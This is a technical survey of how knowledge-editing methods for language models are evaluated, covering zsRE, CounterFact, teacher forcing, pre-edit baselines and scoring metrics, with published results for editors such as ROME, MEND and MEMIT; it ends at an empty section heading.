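# Benchmarks and metrics for evaluating knowledge edits in language models

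## What a knowledge edit is and how it is tested

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns many facts in training, some of which are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a few facts is expensive. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, tries to change individual facts in a trained model without changing anything else. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?"

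Published success rates for such edits are often close to 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods more strictly and found an average success rate of 38.5%. The measured success rate therefore depends a good deal on how the edit is tested.

### Facts and edit requests

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In the standard example from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the subject is Michael Jordan, the relation is "plays sport" and the object is basketball. To read the fact out of a model, a tester turns the subject and relation into the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and looks at what the model predicts next.

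An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object. The edit request consists of the subject, relation and new object, together with the prompt that expresses them. If the request is to change Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, "baseball" is the target answer and "basketball" is the original answer.

The triple is a narrow notion of a fact. It has a direction, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) notes that its method needs two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". The triple also leaves out whatever follows from the fact, such as which league someone would belong to if they played baseball. The new object need not be true. The field's two dominant datasets are zsRE, which contains real question-and-answer pairs, and CounterFact,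 which contains false statements that a model is unlikely to have been trained on.

### How a model gives an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer y with n tokens, given a question q, is the product of the steps:

P(y | q) = P(y₁ | q) × P(y₂ | q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

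Each factor after the first depends on the answer tokens before it. A tester has to decide where those tokens come from, and there are two common choices.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes an edit with the question "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" and the target answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". For illustration, we can count each word as one token and suppose that the edit fails, with "Stanford" now the most probable first token.

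In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding with natural stopping, the model continues from its own output. It adds "Stanford" to the text, then predicts "University" and stops, giving an entirely wrong answer.

In teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the question and the whole target answer at once and reads off the model's top prediction at each position. The first prediction, "Stanford", is wrong. The model still sees the correct first token, "Massachusetts", when predicting the second, so it very likely predicts "Institute", then "of", then "Technology". Three of the four tokens match, but Liu and colleagues point out that those three could follow from "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

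Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the scored answer. The tester reads exactly four positions, so anything the model might have added after them doesn't affect the score. The technique is normal in training, where the correct answer is available, but people using the model don't have that answer to feed in. Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing as one of the main reasons reported success rates are too high.

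### Seven editors

Seven editing methods recur in the evidence. Three of them, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, are based on the same account of how a model stores facts. Every layer of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, contains a feed-forward block. Meng and colleagues, in the paper that introduced ROME, treat a weight matrix in that block as a lookup table, in which the key is a vector that encodes the subject and the value is a vector that encodes what the model recalls about the subject. Editing a fact then means changing the value that one key retrieves.

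- FT-M is a form of fine-tuning: it trains the model further on the edit request and computes the error on the target answer's tokens alone.
- MEND passes the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make through a small auxiliary network, which has learned beforehand to turn it into a more targeted one.
- ROME alters one weight matrix in one middle layer so that the subject's key retrieves exactly the new value.
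- MEMIT writes many facts together, fits their new values as closely as it can, and spreads the change over several layers.
- AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in the paper of that name, computes a change much as MEMIT does but confines it to directions that should not affect a large sample of other facts.
- GRACE leaves the weights alone and keeps its edits in a separate codebook, which takes over when the model's internal representation of an input falls close enough to a stored key.
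- WISE keeps edits in a side memory, and a router sends each query either there or to the model's original memory.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, but ROME imposes the new fact as a strict equality and MEMIT as a least-squares fit. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats MEMIT as the representative method of its kind.

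A change to shared weights can also change the model's answers about other facts, while an add-on memory can fail to apply an edit to a question it should cover. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) reports that at one setting of the distance threshold, 40% of unseen test questions matched no key in the codebook, so the edits could not affect them.

### Three properties, and why a test needs all of them

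Efficacy, which many papers call reliability, is whether the edited model gives the target answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is whether the model still gives that answer when the prompt is reworded, for example as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" Specificity, or locality, is whether the edit leaves other knowledge unchanged. After the Jordan edit, the model should still answer "basketball" for Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson.

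Any one of these is easy to satisfy alone. For example, an editor that does nothing has perfect specificity. WISE came close to this when Liu and colleagues used it to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Efficacy moved from 13.7% to 13.8%, and the model's top prediction on the specificity prompts stayed the same 99.4% of the time, by far the best specificity in that comparison.

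At the other extreme, an editor that makes the model answer "baseball" to every question has perfect efficacy and generalization. Meng and colleagues came close to this case with a version of MEND that they trained on CounterFact. On GPT-2 XL, it reached 100% efficacy and 97.0% on rephrased prompts. But on prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the original answer was more probable than the target in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit.

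The generalization metric detects editors that tie the new answer to one wording of the prompt. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Llama-3-8b with teacher forcing, GRACE scored 100% on CounterFact's edit prompts but 0.8% on the rephrased ones.

Some papers test further properties. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues also measure fluency, since a model that responds with "baseball baseball baseball" has produced the right word but not fluent text.

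### The parts of an evaluation

Each of these scores depends on a series of choices. Yang and colleagues separate four of them: the input, the generation strategy, the truncation of the output and the metric. A full description also includes the choice of data, which comes before these four, and the averaging and the number of edits, which come after.

1. The record. A dataset pairs each edit request with the prompts that test it. One record in QAEdit, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, contains the edit prompt "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the target "Horacio Coppola", the rephrasing "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and an unrelated question about a clock tower in London.
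2. The prompt. The tester can repeat the edit prompt word for word, rephrase it, or put an instruction such as "Please answer the question" in front.
3. Decoding. The model's earlier tokens come either from the target answer (teacher forcing) or from the model itself (free generation).
4. The cut. The tester reads as many tokens as the target answer has, or reads on until the model produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or an end-of-text marker.
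5. The scoring rule. It may count matching tokens, demand the exact answer, ask only whether the target is more probable than the original answer, or leave the verdict to a second language model.
6. Averaging. Scores run over tokens, then over records, and sometimes over properties as well. Meng and colleagues combine efficacy, generalization and specificity in a harmonic mean, which one very low value drags down. The CounterFact-trained MEND ends up at 14.9 on this measure, below the 30.5 of the unedited model.
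7. The number of edits. In single editing each edit goes into a fresh copy of the model. In batch editing many go in together, and in sequential editing one follows another in the same model.

Two papers can use the same dataset, method and score name and still differ at one of these points. Fang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3 (8B) in sequence and report an efficacy of 34.6%. Liu and colleagues used it to apply 2,000 zsRE edits to the instruction-tuned version of the same model in a single batch and report 92.3%. The unedited models score within about a point of each other, so the difference between sequential and batch editing probably accounts for most of the gap.

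### The pre-edit baseline

That last comparison was possible only because both papers report the unedited model's score on the same test. This pre-edit baseline is rarely zero, as these percentages show.

| Unedited model | Source | zsRE: efficacy / generalization / specificity | CounterFact: efficacy / generalization / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Meng and colleagues (ROME paper) | 22.2 / 21.3 / 24.2 | 22.2 / 24.7 / 78.1 |
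| GPT-J | Fang and colleagues | 26.3 / 25.8 / 27.4 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | Fang and colleagues | 37.0 / 36.3 / 31.9 | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 38.1 / 37.6 / 38.6 | 7.6 / 10.5 / 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 36.4 / 35.4 / 38.4 | 13.7 / 16.5 / 85.9 |

The reasons differ between the datasets. The target answers in zsRE are mostly true, so a model may already give some of them, and teacher forcing adds credit for tokens that are easy to guess from the ones before. CounterFact's targets are false, and its usual efficacy score measures only how often the model gives the target a higher probability than the original answer. A baseline of 7.9% means the unedited model gave the false answer the higher probability in about one record in thirteen.

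Without the unedited model's score for comparison, a reader can overestimate either the damage or the success of editing. ROME's specificity of 24.2% on zsRE with GPT-2 XL is exactly the same as the unedited model's, so the low score doesn't show that editing damaged the model. WISE's efficacy of 40.6% on zsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct is only 2.5 points above the unedited model's, so little of that score can be credited to editing.

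An editor that does nothing scores perfectly on specificity if the tester compares the edited model with its own earlier behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues do this with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. But the specificity columns show that when the tester uses reference answers from a dataset instead, even the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct falls short of a perfect score, by about 10 points on CounterFact and more than 60 on zsRE.

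Another remedy is to choose the records so that the baseline is zero. Yang and colleagues test each model only on the QAEdit questions it answered wrongly before editing, which leaves between 10,213 and 12,715 of the 19,249 records, depending on the model. However, the baseline is zero only under the scoring rule used to filter the records. A model that generates a wrong answer on its own can still match some of the target's tokens under teacher forcing, so changing the scoring rule requires measuring the baseline again.

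## zsRE: question answering as a test of edits

zsRE is short for zero-shot relation extraction, a task unrelated to editing. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) wanted a system that could read a sentence and extract facts of a type it had not seen in training. They turned each relation into a question. For example, the system reads "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" and answers "Where did Turing study?"

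The facts in zsRE come from WikiReading, a dataset that matches entries in the knowledge base Wikidata with Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers each saw four sentences about one relation, with the subject replaced by "x" and the answer underlined, and wrote a question that fitted all four. Other workers tried to answer the questions from new sentences, and the researchers dropped the questions that failed too often. This left 1,192 question templates for 120 relations. Each template works for every subject of its relation, so about $1,250 of annotation produced more than 30 million examples.

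De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, were the first to use the dataset for editing. They removed the sentences, so that a model has to answer from what it learned in training. They also dropped the zero-shot part by splitting the data again so that training and test had the same relations. They preferred zsRE to better-known question-answering datasets because it already contained human-written paraphrases, which they could use to test generalization. They edited BART, a small model with 139 million parameters, after training it on zsRE questions. Even with that training, it answered only 22.1% of the validation questions exactly right.

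Mitchell and colleagues reused this data for MEND and added an unrelated question to each record. Meng and colleagues then evaluated ROME on 10,000 of these records.

### One record

Meng and colleagues print this record in full:

| Part of the record | Content | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Panzer 58 | |
| Edit prompt | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | Efficacy |
| Target answer | 1958 | |
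| Rephrasing | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Generalization |
| Unrelated question | When did the wave hill walk off end | Specificity |
| Reference answer | 16 August 1975 | |

The rephrasing is clumsy because a machine produced it. Only 30% of zsRE had human paraphrases, so De Cao and colleagues made more by back-translation. They translated each question into German and back into English, kept 25 versions, and then discarded any that the unedited BART answered differently from the original question.

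This procedure biases the generalization test in two directions. The filter keeps rewordings that BART already treated as the same question, which makes the test easier, at least for BART. But back-translation can change the meaning, and then an edited model may fail even if the edit was good. De Cao and colleagues tested their editor, KnowledgeEditor, on both kinds of paraphrase, and it scored 86.5% on the machine-made ones and 92.1% on the human ones. They suspected that some of the machine-made questions were not fluent or not equivalent to the originals.

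### Where the unrelated questions come from

Papers differ on where the unrelated questions come from. Meng and colleagues say that Mitchell and colleagues sampled "a random dataset element", which suggests another zsRE question. Some later papers give the source as Natural Questions, a dataset of Google search queries.

In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues took the unrelated question from whichever dataset the model was trained on, zsRE or Natural Questions. One of their zsRE records pairs an edit about the continent of Mount Andrews with a question about which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to. They used Natural Questions for the models trained on it because they wanted to measure the loss of accuracy on the questions those models had learned to answer.

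The unrelated question in the Panzer 58 record leaves "wave hill" uncapitalized and has no question mark. It looks more like a search query than a zsRE template, so the version that Meng and colleagues used probably took its unrelated questions from Natural Questions. In both versions, the unrelated question is chosen at random, without regard to the subject of the edit.

### The 2022 results on GPT-2 XL

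Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other editors on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that is now of mainly historical interest. Each edit went into a fresh copy of the model. KnowledgeEditor, like MEND, uses an auxiliary network to work out the weight change, and the researchers tested both in their standard form and after training them on zsRE. These are the percentages:

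| Editor | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-2 XL) | 22.2 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 92.3 | 23.4 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 65.5 | 24.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on zsRE | 92.4 | 23.8 |
| MEND | 75.9 | 24.1 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 24.2 |

ROME had the highest efficacy by a narrow margin. On the rephrased questions, it scored below the two editors trained on zsRE, MEND (99.3%) and KnowledgeEditor (90.0%).

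Specificity hardly changes after editing. Every editor scores between 23.2% and 24.9%, with a margin of error of about half a point on each score, and KnowledgeEditor scores above the unedited model. The zsRE specificity test appears to miss some damage, since the same fine-tuning method, on the same model, cut specificity from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact, where the test prompts are about similar subjects.

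Meng and colleagues say that the zsRE score "is not a sensitive measure of model damage". They explain that the unrelated questions come from a huge space of possible facts, while an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects. For example, an edit to a fact about the Panzer 58 might well change the model's answers about other tanks, but is much less likely to change its answer about the date of an Australian strike.

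I think the scoring method is a second reason. The score in the table compares the edited model's answer with a reference answer. The unedited model already gets most of these answers wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower the score. The results of De Cao and colleagues support this explanation. Fine-tuning all of BART's layers changed about 32% of its answers to other questions, but its accuracy fell by only 4.5% of its starting value.

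The MEND paper showed the same problem a year earlier. On T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, KnowledgeEditor succeeded in 4% of cases and MEND in 89%, yet both reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by less than 0.1 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that T5 may not have finished learning to answer questions, so each edit also gave it a little useful training.

Specificity on zsRE does vary in some other set-ups. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a specificity of 15.5% for the unedited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After single edits, it fell to 13.5% with AlphaEdit, 10.5% with MEND and 3.0% with ROME. These results suggest that zsRE can sometimes detect damage, but it is hard to say why specificity varied here, because the model and the editors' success rates both differ greatly from those of 2022 (ROME's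 efficacy here is only 36%). Liu and colleagues took up the quality of the unrelated questions again in 2026.

### Targets that were already likely

The efficacy column has its own problem with the choice of target answers, which Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* before ROME appeared.

De Cao and colleagues needed a plausible new answer for each question. If the question was about a head of state, for instance, the new answer should be a person and not an arbitrary string. They generated these answers with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable answers as it generates. The top answer was the model's own prediction, and they used the runners-up as targets. The target of each edit was therefore an answer to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability.

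Such a switch is easier to make. Most editors try to reduce the loss −log P(target | question). Suppose the model's top answer has a probability of 0.3. A runner-up with a probability of 0.2 starts with a loss of 1.6 and needs only a small increase in probability to become the top answer. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 starts with a loss of 9.2, and the editor has to raise its probability several thousandfold.

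Hase and colleagues also object that these tests included questions the model had already answered correctly. They consider it more valuable to test whether editors can correct wrong answers. They report that this is harder than switching the model to a similar output, and conclude that earlier work had overestimated its methods. In their experiments, ordinary optimizers generally beat learned editors at making a single update, whereas De Cao and colleagues had found the best overall balance with a learned editor. Hase and colleagues also used other datasets and metrics, so the choice of targets may not fully explain the different results.

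Mitchell and colleagues defend the original targets as realistic stand-ins for the edits people would want to make. One of their examples changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa, which is false but still tests whether an editor can change a person's birthplace. They add that MEND also worked reliably when they informally tested it on real errors, using true answers as the targets.

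How far the objection applies to later work depends on the version of zsRE. The runners-up came from BART, and an answer that is likely under BART may not be likely under a different model. Meng and colleagues state that all zsRE records contain true facts, and the target in the Panzer 58 record is the tank's real date. But *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) says that the targets come from BART's top predictions, and Yang and colleagues call each entry a counterfactual statement. More than one version is probably in circulation. *O-Edit* (2024), for example, uses the copy that comes with EasyEdit, a software toolkit for knowledge editing. Comparing two zsRE scores therefore requires checking which answers the editing methods had to insert.

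### Reading a score against its baseline

On zsRE an editor starts from a baseline of 22.2% with GPT-2 XL and 38.1% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the available improvement an editor achieved. With a baseline b and a post-edit score s, both in percent, that share is

(s − b) / (100 − b)

The correction barely changes ROME's 2022 score, which goes from 99.8% to (99.8 − 22.2) / (100 − 22.2) = 99.7%. It matters much more for mid-range scores. A score of 50% is 36% of the possible improvement on GPT-2 XL, but only 19% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The formula is a rough guide, since it holds only if editing preserves whatever the model already got right.

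Even a respectable-looking score can be lower than the unedited model's. After sequential editing of Llama-3 (8B), MEMIT scores 34.6%, compared with 37.0% for the unedited model.

The baseline also varies widely between set-ups. It is only 3.0% for the DeepSeek model in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, so a reader can't assume that the 22% or 38% from another paper applies.

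zsRE edits can also be limited to questions the model answers incorrectly, as in QAEdit. *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks* (2024) trains a model on 10,000 zsRE examples, tests it on another 10,000, and takes its edits only from the questions the model got wrong.

### What passing the test requires

Even with a low baseline, an editor can pass zsRE without changing much of the model's knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues tested a simple cache that, much like GRACE, returns a stored answer whenever a question's internal representation is close enough to that of an edited question. On BART, the cache succeeded on more than 99% of edited and rephrased questions, compared with 98% for MEND, and both caused the same small loss of accuracy elsewhere.

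The cache worked only with a well-chosen similarity threshold. Halving the threshold cut its success to 70%, and doubling it lowered accuracy on other questions by 22 percentage points. But the existence of a good threshold suggests that zsRE's rephrasings are close to the original questions and its unrelated questions are far from them. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the cache's success to short, simple inputs with one subject, one relation and one object. On longer passages from Wikipedia, the cache failed almost completely.

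The question format is another limitation. GPT-2 XL was trained to continue text, with no special training in answering questions. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) argues that an edit in question form may mainly teach such a model to answer a question. In its tests of successful zsRE edits, the model failed to produce the new fact 70% of the time when given an unfinished sentence instead of the question.

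The 70% figure may be somewhat too high. In one of the published failures, the edited answer to a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth is "1904", and the test sentence is "Martha Neumark was born on". The natural continuation is a day or a month, so a model that had learned the edit could still fail. Even so, badly matched prompts probably don't account for the whole 70%, and the standard zsRE test would miss the problem entirely because its rephrasings are also questions.

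### Use in 2026

zsRE is still a standard benchmark. *MetaKE* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, calls it "widely used" and pairs it with CounterFact, and Liu and colleagues also use both in their 2026 comparison of editors. Comparability is one reason to keep it: *MetaKE* gives direct comparison with earlier work as an aim of its experimental design. It also recommends zsRE as particularly suitable for testing paraphrases and specificity. For specificity, that recommendation is hard to square with the 2022 results, in which seven very different editors got almost the same score.

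## CounterFact: inserting false facts and checking similar subjects

In some versions of zsRE, the model already considers the target answer likely before the edit, and the unrelated questions are too remote from the edit to reveal much damage. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to address both problems and released it with ROME. Each record contains a false statement to insert, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and prompts about similar subjects, such as the Louvre, whose answers should stay the same.

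Meng and colleagues also wanted to check whether an edit had changed a fact or only a phrase. On their project page, they explain that knowledge, unlike words repeated by rote, carries over to other contexts. CounterFact therefore also tests what an edited model writes about the subject when it isn't asked for the fact directly.

### Why the facts are false

When the target facts are true, as in most of zsRE, part of an editor's score can come from what the model learned before the edit. A false fact is normally less probable than the true one at first, so if it is more probable after the edit, the edit is the likely cause. Meng and colleagues chose false statements to make the test harder, citing the objection by Hase and colleagues that earlier benchmarks were too easy.

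In the pre-edit baselines, however, GPT-2 XL gives the false answer the higher probability in 22.2% of records. On average, the true answer is only 4.8 percentage points more probable than the false one on GPT-2 XL and 7.2 points more probable on GPT-J. These models probably gave many of the true answers low probabilities too, so a good number of the edits replaced facts that the model had barely learned.

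### How a record is made

CounterFact draws on Wikidata and ParaRel, a dataset of facts with hand-written paraphrases. For each relation, ParaRel has a set of sentence templates, such as "{} plays the sport of", with a gap that any subject of that relation can fill. Meng and colleagues print a record about Gazi University in Ankara that illustrates the steps.

1. The edit request. They take the true triple (Gazi University, headquarters location, Ankara) and pick one template, which gives the edit prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". They draw the target answer from the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, here "Glasgow". The target is therefore the right kind of answer, a place and not a person.
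2. Two paraphrases. Two other templates for the relation give "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in".
3. Ten neighbourhood prompts. A Wikidata query finds other subjects with the same relation and the same original answer, in this case organizations with headquarters in Ankara. One of the prompts is "TRT Avaz is based in", and the answer should still be "Ankara" after the edit.
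4. Generation prompts. These are hand-written openings that call for the fact indirectly, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by restaurants including".
5. Reference texts. These are Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the target answer is really true, here organizations in Glasgow.

The third step is the main difference from zsRE. Meng and colleagues expect edits to have more side effects on these subjects because the model's internal representations of them are close to that of the edited subject. CounterFact+, a later extension, makes the prompts about these subjects harder to pass.

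The full dataset has 21,919 records with 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. It averages 645 records per relation, which implies 34 relations. Records often share neighbourhood prompts. Ten per record would total more than 219,000, but the dataset contains only 82,650 distinct prompts, so each appears in between two and three records on average. The Gazi record lists ten generation prompts, only three of them distinct. The repeats are deliberate, because the model samples its continuations at random and repeating a prompt produces more than one sample.

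Building records from templates also produces some odd ones. One edit has the musician Frank Jakobsen play "pastoral". In Wikidata this refers to pastoral music, but the prompt doesn't make that clear, and several edited models wrote about landscapes instead. In one record from Meng and colleagues' MEMIT paper, the target "goaltender" replaces "linebacker", but the edit prompt is just "Percy Snow, the", which has many sensible continuations. The paraphrases in the same record start with an irrelevant sentence, such as "It is found in the Indomalayan realm", so they test whether the edit still works when both the context and the wording change.

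### Scores from probabilities

Let o be the original answer, o* the target answer and p a prompt. All six basic scores compare the probabilities that the edited model assigns to o and o* given p.

| Property | Prompts | Success score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edit prompt | ES = share with P(o* given p) > P(o given p) | EM = mean of P(o* given p) − P(o given p) |
| Generalization | The paraphrases | PS = the same share | PM = the same mean |
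| Specificity | The neighbourhood prompts | NS = share with P(o given p) > P(o* given p) | NM = mean of P(o given p) − P(o* given p) |

Suppose that after the Gazi edit the model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 3%, "Ankara" 2% and "Istanbul" 20%. ES counts the edit as a success because "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara", although the model would most likely answer "Istanbul". This test is much more lenient than requiring the target to be the model's top answer. The magnitude is more informative, since the difference for this record is only one percentage point.

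Success and magnitude scores can give quite different impressions of the same editor. ROME's success score on GPT-2 XL falls only from 100% on the edit prompts to 96.4% on the paraphrases, but its magnitude falls from 97.9 to 62.7 points. With MEND, the target is more probable than the original answer on 65.4% of the paraphrases, by an average of just 12.2 points. Meng and colleagues already report only the success scores in the MEMIT paper.

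### Combining three scores into one

An editor can usually buy generalization at the cost of specificity, or the reverse. Meng and colleagues therefore combine the three success scores in a harmonic mean, S:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scores 100, 96.4 and 75.4:

S = 3 / (0.0100 + 0.0104 + 0.0133) = 89.2

Fine-tuning scores 100, 87.9 and 40.4:

S = 3 / (0.0100 + 0.0114 + 0.0248) = 65.0

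The published value for fine-tuning is 65.1, and the difference is due to rounding. Ordinary averages would be 90.6 and 76.1, so the harmonic mean widens the gap between the two editors from about 14 points to 24. More than half of the denominator in fine-tuning's harmonic mean comes from its low specificity. One more point of specificity would raise fine-tuning's S by about 0.85, compared with 0.18 for one more point of generalization.

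The two versions of MEND show the effect more clearly. Standard MEND scores 99.1, 65.4 and 37.9, and the version trained on CounterFact scores 100, 97.0 and 5.5. Both have an ordinary average of 67.5, but their harmonic means are 57.9 and 14.9.

An editor that made every edit work and left the neighbourhood score at its baseline of 78.1% would reach an S of 91.5, so ROME's 89.2 is close to the practical ceiling. A rise in S is not enough to show that editing worked, because a model so badly damaged that it ranked the two answers at random would get about 50% on each test and an S of about 50, well above the unedited model's 30.5.

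### Scores for generated text

Two further scores use the text that the model writes after the generation prompts. The first measures fluency, or more exactly the absence of repetition. It uses the entropy of the word sequences in the text:

Hₙ = −Σ fₙ(k) log₂ fₙ(k)

Here fₙ(k) is the share of n-word sequences in the text that are k. The text "baseball baseball baseball baseball" contains only one distinct pair of adjacent words, with a share of 1, so H₂ is zero. In a 100-word text with no repeated pair, each of the 99 pairs has a share of 1/99, so H₂ is log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits.

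Meng and colleagues' MEMIT paper gives the fluency score as ⅔H₂ + 4⁄3H₃, which gives more weight to three-word sequences. The ROME paper describes it as a weighted average, which would be half as large. Undamaged models score around 620 in the published tables, so the tables probably show the average in bits, multiplied by 100. The score detects models that keep repeating a word, but it can't detect nonsense, since a string of random words would score higher than good prose.

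The second score measures consistency with the edit. It turns each text into a vector with one entry per word, using TF-IDF weights, which count how often a word occurs and give more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The score is the cosine similarity between the vector u of the generated text and the vector v of the reference texts:

RS = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A model that places Gazi University in Glasgow should write about it in words that also occur in articles about Glasgow organizations. The range in practice is narrow, since unedited GPT-2 XL scores 31.9 out of 100 and the best editor scores only 41.9.

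Descriptions of the reference text differ. Meng and colleagues use articles about other subjects that share the target answer. The MEMIT paper describes the reference in one place as a text about the edited subject and in another as a text about the target answer. An article about the edited subject would be a poor reference. The real article on Gazi University, for example, presumably mentions Ankara, so using it would reward a failed edit.

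### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues tested eight editors on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 records, making each edit in a fresh copy of the model. One of the editors, Knowledge Neurons, looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes the weights attached to them. The table's first three columns are percentages.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | S | Fluency | Consistency |
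|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-2 XL) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 383.0 | 24.5 |
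| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 570.0 | 33.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 621.9 | 41.9 |

Specificity varied by less than two points between editors on zsRE, but on CounterFact it ranged from 5.5% to 75.4% and traded off against generalization. Limiting the weight changes in fine-tuning protected neighbouring subjects but lowered generalization by 39 points. Training MEND or KnowledgeEditor on CounterFact made nearly every edit work, but the model then also gave the new answer for almost all neighbouring subjects. ROME was the only editor to do well on both measures, with specificity 2.7 points below the baseline.

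The ranking also depends on the set-up. On GPT-J, with 2,000 records, ROME had an S of 91.5, while plain fine-tuning dropped to 25.5 because its specificity was only 10.3%. The larger model may not fully explain the drop, because Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned a different layer in each model. They chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J, using 50 CounterFact records.

The number of records seems to matter less. GPT-J's baseline efficacy was 16.3% on 2,000 records and 15.2% on the MEMIT paper's 10,000 edits, a difference within the margin of error. Later papers often use a subset too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), for instance, tests ROME on the first 2,000 records.

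The generated texts show some damage that the scores don't measure. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model edited with limited fine-tuning generated text describing the island as a university campus. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model edited with ROME generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift" and note that it is hard to detect with numbers. The neighbourhood prompts can't detect it because they are about other subjects.

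Later work suggests that this gap matters. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 edits and checked two facts that each edit should have left unchanged, one about the edited subject and one about something unrelated. On Llama-3 (8B), the four editors they tested, including ROME and AlphaEdit, damaged the facts about the edited subject more often than the unrelated facts.

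### What human readers noticed

Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare generated texts for 50 edits. Three volunteers judged each edit, ranking texts from the unedited GPT-2 XL, from ROME and from limited fine-tuning, once for consistency with the inserted fact and once for fluency.

Readers were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent than the text from limited fine-tuning, but 1.3 times as likely to find the fine-tuned model's text more fluent. The automatic fluency scores were nearly equal, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for limited fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues conclude that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their other metrics do not detect.

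One of the printed examples shows how this can happen. The edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, and the prompt was about the language people speak there. The model edited with ROME produced loosely connected fragments of news about China and its currency. All three readers found this text the most consistent with the edit but the fine-tuned model's text the most fluent. An entropy score doesn't penalize the fragments because they rarely repeat themselves.

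The evidence for a general loss of fluency is weak, though. If there were no ties, a factor of 1.3 means readers preferred the fine-tuned model's text in about 57% of 150 comparisons. Chance could produce a result that far from 50%, even if the three judgments of each text were independent. The preference for ROME on consistency, at about 64%, is too large for chance to explain.

### The version for many edits

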